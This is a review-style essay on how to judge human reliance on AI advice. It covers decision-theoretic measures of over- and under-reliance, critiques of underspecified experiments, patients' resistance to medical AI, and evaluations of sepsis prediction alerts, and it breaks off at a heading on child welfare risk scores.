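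The hindsight rule can also produce contradictory diagnoses. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be relying on the AI too little. But researchers applying the rule to such experiments have found that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which the rule counts as relying on the AI too much. The rule also treats all errors alike, whether the AI was nearly as likely to be right as the person who wrongly sided with it or very unlikely to be right.

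### Measuring what reliance costs

Guo and colleagues use the best score a person could expect from the information she had as their benchmark, instead of hindsight. They treat her as choosing between the AI's recommendation and the one she would have made on her own. They assume she forms her own view and looks at the AI's before deciding.

For example, suppose a human and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 45 of the 50 routine cases but only 15 of the 50 unusual ones. The user can tell which kind of case she is looking at, knows these success rates, and gets a point for each correct answer.

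Her reliance level is how often she goes with the AI when the two recommendations differ:

*γ* = Pr(*a* = *y*<sup>AI</sup> | *y*<sup>AI</sup> ≠ *y*<sup>H</sup>)

Here *a* is her final answer, *y*<sup>AI</sup> is the AI's recommendation and *y*<sup>H</sup> is her own judgment. Cases where *y*<sup>AI</sup> and *y*<sup>H</sup> are the same don't count, because we can't tell from them whether she is following the AI or her own judgment.

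The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI and never following it:

*R*<sub>0</sub> = max{E[*S*(*y*<sup>AI</sup>, *y*)], E[*S*(*y*<sup>H</sup>, *y*)]}

*S* is the score for an answer when the truth is *y*, and E is the expected value. In the example, always following the AI scores 45 + 15 = 60 and never following it scores 40, so the baseline is 60. Participants in the MBA experiments had to choose one forecaster for all their paid forecasts, so the best score they could expect was a baseline of this kind.

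The rational benchmark is the best expected score for someone who decides case by case, using everything she can see (*v*):

*R* = E[max{E[*S*(*y*<sup>AI</sup>, *y*) | *v*], E[*S*(*y*<sup>H</sup>, *y*) | *v*]}]

In the example, she should follow the AI in every routine case and herself in every unusual one. That scores 45 + 35 = 80, with a reliance level of 50%. The value of complementation, Δ = *R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>, is the benchmark minus the baseline, which is 20 points here. It is the most that a human and an AI can gain by working together rather than leaving every case to the better one.

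A real person will usually score less than the benchmark. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate *R*<sup>m</sup>, the best score someone could get while following the AI exactly as often as this person did. If *B* is the person's actual score, the loss has two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*<sup>m</sup>) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*<sup>m</sup> − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Because both are fractions of the value of complementation, a person whose losses add up to more than 1 has done worse than the baseline.

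| When the user follows the AI | Reliance level | Score | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All routine cases, no unusual ones | 50% | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| A random half of all cases | 50% | 50 | 80 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only 30 of the routine cases | 30% | 64 | 64 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Always | 100% | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Never | 0% | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0 |

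The user who follows the AI in a random half of the cases has exactly the "appropriate" reliance level, but she scores only 50, which is worse than if she had followed it in every case. The other user follows the AI in only 30 cases, all routine, and overrules it in the remaining 70, although it is right in 60 of the 100 cases. Judged only by how often he agrees with the AI, he would probably be called averse. He does under-rely on it, since following it in the other 20 routine cases would have added 16 points to his score, but he still scores 64 to the AI's 60.

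Agreement rates alone therefore can't show who is biased. Baltes and colleagues object to software research that equates trust with how often developers accept an AI's suggestions. They note that some of this research has co-authors who work for companies with a commercial interest in adoption.

The example also shows that judging reliance by hindsight can be unfair. The ideal user accepts wrong advice in five routine cases and rejects correct advice in 15 unusual ones. Under the hindsight rule, the first group counts as over-reliance and the second as under-reliance, although nobody with her information could have expected to do better.

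Her doubts are useful because she can tell the cases apart. If all 100 cases looked the same to her, the benchmark would fall to 60 and she should always follow the AI. So a doctor who overrules a program "because this patient is different" might be right or wrong, depending on whether she can recognize the patients for whom the program does badly.

The framework covers only a choice between two recommendations, so it doesn't fit a person who guesses someone's weight, sees an algorithm's estimate and settles on a number in between. It also doesn't show whether someone who followed the AI in the wrong cases misjudged the AI or herself.

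### Three experiments reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to three published experiments, and reached different conclusions from the original researchers about what was going wrong.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with varying amounts of help from an AI. Lai and Tan ranked the kinds of help by how well people did and how often they accepted the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues found that following the AI every time would have beaten the participants' performance with every kind of help. Even an ideal decision-maker who had the AI's answer would have gained very little from also having the human's. People who overruled the AI mostly did worse as a result, so there is some basis for saying they under-relied on it, at least if they knew how accurate it was. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy also did better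 than those who saw a heatmap highlighting words in the review. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but those who knew the accuracy were better at choosing which answers to accept.

Bansal and colleagues tested people on multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their scores further. The researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more. Persuading them to trust the AI less in general would hardly have helped, but showing them where it tended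 to fail might have.

In the last experiment, Fogliato and colleagues had online participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predict whether each would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others made their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who had predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped them follow the AI about as often as they should, but not to see when it was wrong.

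These results depend on an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have known, which is hard to make when nearly every case is unique. The main calculations treat the cases in the experiment as if they were all the cases there are. With unique texts, such as hotel reviews, this amounts to assuming that the ideal decision-maker already knows the answers, so the benchmark again relies on hindsight. This makes the hotel result more convincing, because even such a generous benchmark was barely better than always following the AI, but it probably exaggerates how far the LSAT participants fell short. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids the problem, and report that their conclusions held.

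### What participants need to know

The user in the 100-case example knew how often the AI was right in routine and unusual cases. Real participants often don't, and Hullman and colleagues argue that this limits what researchers can conclude about them. An experiment can show that people decided badly only if a perfectly rational agent could have worked out the best decision from the information they were given. Participants need to know what they can choose, how the researchers will score each choice, and enough about how the information they see relates to the truth.

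One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. Participants lose 50 cents each time they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the model is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. (They also see a confidence score, but the instructions don't explain exactly what it measures.)

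The missing base rate, the share of flights that are late, can reverse the right decision. Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and that 10 flights in 100 are late. The model will correctly flag 8 of those, but it will also flag 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Only 8 of its 26 warnings will be right, so people should ignore a warning and book. If 50 flights in 100 are late, 40 of its 50 warnings will be right, and people should listen. A participant who ignores the warnings is making a mistake only in the second case, and she can't tell which case she is in. Parasuraman and Riley blamed false alarms on the same neglect of rarity, but here the experimenters have withheld the base rate.

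Hullman and colleagues then looked at 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Seven were about perceptions or tastes, such as opinions of recommended music, where no answer was correct. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, for instance that they relied on the AI too much or too little. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of those 10 did so for only some of the groups they compared. Twenty-five did not give enough information, and four described their methods too vaguely to tell. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), the version presented at a human-computer interaction conference, gives the same count of 10 out of 39.

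Scoring was often a problem too. In 25 of the 39 studies, researchers scored participants by one rule and paid them by another. Fourteen paid a flat fee regardless of what participants decided. In the blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), Hullman says many experiments of this kind aren't very informative because "the decision task is defined too loosely".

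The count doesn't show that participants in the other studies decided well. It undermines both claims that people trust AI too much and claims that they trust it too little. It comes from a sample of older computing conference studies coded by two of the paper's authors, so the share could be different elsewhere. Some experiments on algorithm aversion meet the standard. Filiz and colleagues, for instance, gave their participants everything they needed to find the better bet.

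Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers who rely on participants' own knowledge, such as a traveler's sense of how often flights are late, are also grading them on whether their prior beliefs happen to match the data the researchers picked. It is better to record each participant's own prediction before showing the AI's, and then determine which of the two the participant should have followed, as Guo and colleagues do.

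The same difficulty remains in newer work. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in Britain 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it most. Participants rated how far they trusted each prediction, and the researchers compared the ratings with the model's real performance. They also varied how they introduced the AI. Only one introduction reliably affected calibration for individual predictions. It warned of a limitation by showing that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but the researchers did not reveal the true diagnoses, so participants had little chance to learn from experience which predictions to trust.

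### Small worlds and large worlds

All these standards require somebody to know what a good outcome is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that for many real decisions nobody does. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because, as it correctly claims, that path is shorter. But the path has no trees to shelter under. The hiker takes it, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's claim about distance was perfectly calibrated, but knowing that does very little to help us judge whether she made a good decision.

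Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between small-world and large-world problems. In a small world, people can list the possible outcomes and know, or could in principle find out, how likely each one is. A bet on a model with a known success rate is a small-world problem. In a large world, some outcomes or even the goals are unknown, and more data may not help. Benk and Sokol note that Leonard Savage, whose work underlies the kind of decision theory that Guo and colleagues use, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems.

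They object to calibrated trust for three reasons. It requires someone who can say whether the AI was correct. It assumes that the person's goals stay fixed, although people often work out what they want while they are deciding, and the AI's advice may change it. It also reduces the decision to whether to trust the AI, when the hiker could have dealt with the uncertainty in other ways, such as waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or calling a more experienced friend.

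The hiker is a weaker example than they need. The tool correctly identified the shorter path, but she presumably cared more about getting home safely. Guo and colleagues could handle this with a scoring rule that counts injuries as well as minutes, and Jacovi and colleagues could say that she trusted the tool to uphold the wrong contract. The objection is stronger for someone deciding whether to emigrate. She can't list everything that might happen to her abroad, and living there may change what she values, so no scoring rule written in advance would capture what she is trying to achieve.

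Hullman and colleagues had already given the decision theorists' answer to this kind of objection. Without a benchmark, researchers can still describe what people do and test whether access to an AI changes it, but they can't conclude that people decided badly. In Hullman and colleagues' view, researchers who reject this definition of a good decision should defend another standard just as rigorously. Benk and Sokol reply that this "rules out precisely the settings of most interest". They would rather judge the process, by asking whether people framed the decision in a way that reflected their goals and chose a suitable strategy. But they describe their own scheme as rudimentary, and it can't yet show that a particular person reasoned badly. They also admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound her reasoning.

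The two positions have much the same implication for someone accused of algorithm aversion. If the decision is a large-world one, the accuser has no benchmark and hasn't shown that refusing the AI's advice was irrational. The same is true when someone is criticized for following the AI. Some of their beliefs can still be shown to be wrong, though, because large-world decisions often contain small-world questions. For example, if an accurate map shows that the left path is shorter, a hiker who has seen the map and still denies this is wrong, whatever she values.

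### Remedies designed for people who trust too little

Calibrated trust treats too much trust and too little as equally wrong, but people who build AI tools have put more effort into correcting distrust. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) write that researchers who develop visual explanations of AI set out to increase trust, partly because they assumed that users were critical and unlikely to adopt AI. They cite the experiments on algorithm aversion among the work that suggested this.

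In 2025, however, members of Marai's group noticed clinicians "trusting unconditionally" the predictions of a computer model of patients, including some that the team knew were wrong. The software had a gallery of similar past patients to show what each prediction was based on. The people who helped build it loved the gallery, but other users ignored it. Marai and colleagues compare this to spam filters, which most people never care to understand, even when the filters fail. An explanation can't correct the trust of someone who doesn't look at it. These are anecdotes from the group's own projects, so they don't show how common over-reliance is, but they explain why tools designed for curious users may fail with everyone else.

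Marai and colleagues propose a research agenda for "healthy skepticism". They want displays that help people notice errors, even if those people don't want to study the model, without pushing them to reject AI altogether. They give general reasons for doubt: models can fail on kinds of cases missing from their training data, get worse as the world changes, be optimized for the wrong measure of success, and rarely detect their own limits. These reasons are true, but people can't use a general warning to decide which predictions to doubt. In the 100-case example, if a warning led the user who always follows the AI to reject a random fifth of its advice, her score would fall from 60 to 56. She would have to direct her skepticism at the unusual cases to gain from it.

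A definition of calibrated trust can also keep the old preference for trust. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) want researchers to calibrate trust instead of just raising it. They surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about police facial recognition or about paying by face scan. They decided that trust should generally be "moderate-to-high", and counted strong distrust as undertrust and complete trust as overtrust. But they didn't measure how well either system worked. By their standard, someone who mostly distrusts police facial recognition has too little trust, whatever its error rate and whatever he fears the police will do with it. Beltrão and colleagues rightly say that low scores may point to problems with the system and that researchers should interpret them in context. But this means the scores can't show whether the person or the system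 is at fault.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to correct users' trust in a chatbot automatically during hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their software estimates how much the user trusts the chatbot and how trustworthy the chatbot is, subtracts the second number from the first, and intervenes when the gap gets too large. Its possible responses came from research on trust repair, which studies how to win back trust after a system fails. When users trusted the chatbot too much, the software was supposed to respond with explanations. In the logs, however, corrections of the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap in all six cases where they occurred. Six cases are too few to show that corrections work better in general, and Ding and colleagues say they weren't testing for causes.

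Their estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score and changed when a human observer marked something as good or bad for trust and rated how serious it was. Their estimate of the user's trust depended mostly on whether she accepted the chatbot's answers. So a user who accepted an answer because she had checked it herself could still count as trusting too much if the observer judged the chatbot less trustworthy than she did.

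## Patients who refuse a medical AI and clinicians who dismiss its alerts

A patient can believe that a medical AI is accurate for most people and still doubt that it will be accurate for her. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge traced this doubt to "uniqueness neglect", the patient's belief that a machine will overlook what is particular to her. They argued that this belief makes people reluctant to use medical AI, and tested the idea in experiments on preventing, diagnosing and treating illness.

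In one experiment, researchers offered students a free stress assessment. Some students read that a doctor would do it and others that a computer would, with the same accuracy. About 40% signed up for the doctor and 26% for the computer. In another experiment, participants were willing to pay more to switch from a computer to a comparable human than to switch the other way. Neither result shows that anyone misjudged accuracy, because the human and the computer were equally accurate.

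Three further experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, tested whether people would still want a human who was less accurate. Participants compared provider X, who was always human, with provider Y, who was human for some participants and a computer for others. Y performed as well as X, slightly better or much better. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference and higher numbers favoring Y. They favored a better-performing Y less strongly when it was a computer. Longoni and her co-authors concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it outperformed humans.

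Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider…*, pointed out that the same data support a more cheerful conclusion. These are the average ratings when Y was a computer that performed better than the human:

| | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
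| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, so people on average preferred the better computer to the worse human, though less strongly than they would have preferred a better human. Accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether Y was a human or a computer, as measured by partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size. But with an average of 4.64, many people could still have leaned toward the less accurate human. Those people showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense if they cared only about accuracy and believed the figures.

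Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) said in their published reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, that they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. They described the decision as "compensatory", meaning that a large enough advantage in, for example, price or accuracy can outweigh people's reluctance. They cited an experiment in which people repeatedly chose among three providers that differed in price ($20 to $60), accuracy (81% to 87%) and whether they were human. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to a provider's appeal and concluded that being human mattered most, with accuracy a close second.

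That ranking depends on the options. Accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and it might have come first if the range had been wider. People also differed a lot. On the scale the researchers used, being a machine lowered a provider's appeal by 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of 52. If those individual values follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the machine when price and accuracy were equal.

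The two teams therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Longoni and colleagues called the reading that people always prefer a human "obviously wrong". But readers could easily have got that idea from *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don’t Patients Trust It?*, a Harvard Business Review article in which members of the team wrote that patients were reluctant to use medical AI "even when it outperforms human doctors", and that care providers had to find ways to overcome patients' misgivings. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, found that some later papers had cited the experiments as evidence that people reject AI even when it is more accurate.

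### When "it won't fit me" is a good reason

People still value a provider less because it is a machine. This may partly come from a belief about accuracy. In their second commentary, Pezzo and Beckstead suggest that people who see themselves as unusual may not believe the stated accuracy applies to them.

That can be a sound inference, because an accuracy figure is an average. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and a doctor 85%. The AI correctly diagnoses 92% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, but only 72% of those in the remaining tenth. The doctor correctly diagnoses 85% in both groups. A patient in the smaller group is right to choose the doctor, even though the doctor is less accurate overall.

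To reason this way, she needs grounds for thinking that she belongs to such a group and that the doctor will do better with its members. Feeling unusual isn't enough, because doctors find unusual patients difficult too, and the doctor of a patient with a rare combination of symptoms may never have seen a similar case.

The 2019 experiments suggest that many participants had no such grounds. Their reluctance disappeared when they considered care for someone else. If an AI is more accurate than doctors on average, it can't be less accurate for everybody, so at least some of the people who make an exception for themselves must be wrong. People do know more about their own unusual medical traits than about a stranger's, which might justify some exceptions. The reluctance also disappeared when the researchers described the AI as tailoring its care to each patient, which suggests that people were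 responding to a belief about what the AI could do. That belief could be true or false.

MIT Sloan cites skin cancer diagnosis as a task where people resist AI because they want a personal approach, and advises consumers to "be aware of their own biases". This is fair advice for someone who only feels special, but bad advice for someone who has evidence that a system fails people like her.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found evidence of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They studied a commercial score that hospitals used to select patients for a program that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. The score used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, largely because they received less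 of it, so the score underestimated how ill they were. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to enter the program automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. If the program had selected equally ill patients at equal rates, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so anyone who tested it only against costs would have found nothing wrong. A Black patient who expected the score to underrate her needs would have been right on average. She could have had a good reason without seeing the code, because if people like her get less care, records of care will understate how ill they are. The score underrated her because of something she shared with many other patients, so her reason has little to do with uniqueness.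 She would still need to ask whether a doctor choosing patients for the program would have treated her more fairly, since doctors can also underrate Black patients' needs. In practice she probably had no say, because hospitals ran the score themselves.

More recent research suggests that patients pay attention to the right kinds of evidence when they have it. NEJM Clinician describes an experiment in which 3,000 U.S. adults imagined that an AI had diagnosed their rash. They compared two versions of the visit and said which they trusted more. The versions differed in whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed compared with clinicians, whether well-regarded organizations had vetted it, and whether its training data were representative. Ana Bracic, one of the researchers, told EndoAI (2026) that performance mattered most, which surprised her. She argued that measuring what changed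 people's choices was better than asking them what they thought was important.

The subtitle of Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* instead emphasizes patients who refuse AI without a doctor nearby. People can care most about performance and still want a doctor in the room. That would also fit the 2019 experiments, where the reluctance vanished if the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

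A weaker ground for refusing medical AI is the common objection that an algorithm is a "black box" whose reasoning people can't follow. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that this objection rests partly on people overestimating how well they understand human doctors' decisions. Someone who rejects the AI for this reason may therefore be choosing a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow either. However, a patient can ask a doctor questions, get a second opinion or make a complaint, and those could be reasons to prefer the doctor even if her reasoning is no easier to follow.

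Patients can also trust AI too much. Digital Health Insights reports on a study in which people without medical training read medical advice from doctors and from AI. They rated even inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and were at least as likely to say they would follow them. They had no accuracy figures, so they had to judge the answers by how they sounded, and the AI's fluent, jargon-free explanations probably helped. In the rash experiment, participants could choose the better system because the researchers told them how well it performed.

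### Wanting a say

Other patients refuse an AI because they want something besides accuracy. Schaap and colleagues measured how people trade off control against better outcomes, though in investing and dating, not medicine. In three experiments with about 210 people each, participants compared a human expert with an algorithm. The two options varied in how good a result they offered and in whether the user made the final decision.

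In the investment scenario, people strongly preferred a promised return of 21% to one of 3%, and having the final say made only a small difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a real £1 stake, having the final say made no significant difference. In the dating scenario, where the better matchmaker was 95% accurate and the worse one 75%, having the final say mattered more than accuracy. On a scale from 1 (definitely the human expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), people averaged 5.55 when only the algorithm gave them the final say and 2.22 when only the expert did.

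These results suggest that how much people value control depends on the decision. A sevenfold difference in returns would tempt almost anyone to give up control over £1, but few people want to go on a date that somebody else has decided on. Medicine includes both sorts of decision. A patient may happily let software read her X-ray but want the final say on whether to have risky surgery for what it finds. If she turns down a system that would choose her treatment automatically, making it more accurate won't address her objection, but letting her veto its choice might. Schaap and colleagues found a slight preference for humans only in the dating experiment, and they suggest dropping "algorithmic aversion" as a label for a general phenomenon.

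People may also object to an algorithm's goal. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect algorithms to maximize some measured outcome more than they expect humans to, and that they think maximizing is the wrong way to make decisions that could harm someone or limit their rights or resources. Deciding who gets a donated organ is one such decision. If a program ranked patients by the years of life a transplant would add, someone could accept that its predictions are perfect but still think it unfair to put older patients last.

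In the paper's most telling experiment, Dietvorst and Bartels told people that a company trained its employees to maximize outcomes, and people objected to those employees too. So at least some of the resistance is to maximizing outcomes, whether a human or an algorithm does it.

This objection is hard to call an error. Dietvorst and Bartels cite a survey in which only 27% of 73 philosophy professors specializing in ethics endorsed utilitarian principles, which judge actions by how much they add to overall welfare. But the objection depends on a factual belief about how the decision is made, which may be wrong in a particular case. A human transplant committee might apply the same points formula as the program, and a program's designers can rule out some trade-offs in advance. A patient who prefers the committee because she thinks it will consider more than survival should find out whether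 it does.

She should also ask what the algorithm maximizes. Dietvorst and Bartels note that companies often pursue less noble goals than welfare, such as profit. The care-management score didn't maximize profit, but it ranked patients by expected spending when the program was supposed to help the sickest.

### An alert that deserved doubt

A patient who turns down a better AI mostly puts herself at risk, while a clinician who ignores a good alert puts someone else at risk. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a good test case because wrongly dismissing an alert and wrongly trusting one are both serious mistakes. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But clinicians who respond to every false alarm have less time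 for other patients.

Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis prediction model that Epic Systems built into its medical records software. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

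The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains most of the gap through an interview with Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was less useful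 to hospitals and patients. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

The disagreement over definitions matters because an alert is useful only if it tells the clinician something new. A model can score well by detecting sepsis after the clinician suspects it, for instance by picking up on the antibiotics she ordered. Such an alert comes too late to help her.

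The figures from Michigan show what following the alerts would have involved. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so it caught 843, or 33%. A clinician who checked every flagged patient once would therefore have checked

6,971 / 843 ≈ 8.3

patients for each true case. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with about 5% of patients the model didn't flag. So the alerts carried some information, but not much.

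Even this makes them look more useful than they were, because clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients the model caught. Only 183 of the 843 had not received them in time. For each of those patients, clinicians would have had to check

6,971 / 183 ≈ 38

flagged patients. *Transforming sepsis management* gives a much higher figure for the model, about 109 alerts per true case, which probably counts repeated alerts for the same patient and a shorter time to onset.

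Whether to ignore an alert depends on more than how often alerts are wrong. If *p* is the chance that checking leads to earlier treatment, *B* the benefit of that earlier treatment and *C* the cost of a check, a clinician should check when

*p* × *B* > *C*

At Michigan, *p* was at most about 1 in 38. Sepsis is so dangerous that a ten-second glance at the chart could still be worthwhile, but a full examination with blood tests for every flagged patient would be much harder to justify. A clinician who had learned from experience that the alerts rarely gave her new information had good reason to give them little weight, even though Epic's figures suggested otherwise.

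The study evaluated only the model, so it doesn't show how many clinicians ignored alerts or why. The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals, with AUCs in outside evaluations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The same doubt could have been sensible in one hospital and a mistake in another, and a doctor elsewhere couldn't tell from Epic's or Michigan's figures which was true of hers.

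### The model improves

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital could adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. This time the outside results agreed with the developer's, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The new version also outperformed the old one in every health system.

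To compare hospitals fairly, the researchers set the alert threshold in each so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median head start on clinicians, in cases caught | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

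The most important improvement for a clinician is the head start, which is the time from the model's alert to the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In the cases the new model detected, its alert typically came hours before that sign.

False alarms were still common, and the Michigan results suggest that a clinician who judged the model by them could easily have missed how much it had improved. In the 2021 study, the old model flagged 18% of patients, and 12% of those had sepsis. At the threshold in the table, the new one would flag about 19%, and 13% of those would have sepsis. Clinicians would see false alarms at almost the same rate, but the old model caught a third of sepsis cases and the new one would catch 60%. The comparison is rough because the studies defined sepsis differently and sepsis was rarer in the later one. Still,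 clinicians see every false alarm but may never find out that the model failed to flag a patient who later developed sepsis, so it is hard for them to notice when a model starts missing fewer cases.

Lee and See would call this a problem of resolution, since a clinician's trust would hardly change even though the model had improved a lot. A clinician who still judged the new version by the old one would be making a mistake, but she would need to know which version she was using. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still had the old one.

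Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they missed patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Because the alerts were live, they may have prompted some of those orders and made the model look more accurate than it was, though the overall rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new model was introduced. The analysis also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. These patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when the model can't predict sepsis reliably.

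The researchers also checked whether the model worked worse for some groups and found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group. This gives a Black patient reason to worry less about this model than about the care-management score. But the check has a weakness similar to that score's flaw. If clinicians more often fail to recognize sepsis in one group, the missed patients won't count as sepsis cases, and the model's measured performance won't drop when it misses them too.

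### What a slow response can cost

The best-known evidence that dismissing alerts can harm patients comes from another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Adams and colleagues (2022) followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals that used it, focusing on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points for patients the system had also marked as high risk. It adds that several of the researchers disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS.

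A difference of that size is a good reason to take the alerts seriously. But the system flagged every patient in the comparison, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians might respond faster when the symptoms are obvious or the ward is well staffed, and those patients might do better anyway. But they might also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would hide some of the benefit. The researchers could adjust only for differences the hospitals had recorded.

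The comparison also includes only patients who turned out to have sepsis, which a clinician looking at an alert can't know. Adams and colleagues' result therefore doesn't measure the harm from responding to false alerts, such as unnecessary antibiotics and lost time. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) reports that about 27% of TREWS alerts were correct. The result suggests that clinicians should look at TREWS alerts promptly, but not that they should confirm most of them.

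Clinicians at these hospitals seem to have understood the difference. In a companion study, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that they evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Most clinicians looked at the alerts before rejecting most of them, which is what one would hope for when a system's alarms are usually wrong. Counting only how often they agreed with the system could make this look like aversion.

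A randomized trial is a better way to test whether alerts help. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a small one with about 600 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department. For a random half, the records system showed doctors a sepsis warning and notified a pharmacist. Those patients got their first antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist, who could follow up when a busy doctor did not.

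## Officials who override risk scores in child welfare and bail

Child protection agencies use risk scores to help decide which families to investigate, and courts use them to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Officials in both fields can often override the score. In studies of these overrides, child welfare workers seem to have done some good by departing from the score, but most of the bail judges in one large American city made worse decisions when they did so.

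### A faulty score in Allegheny County

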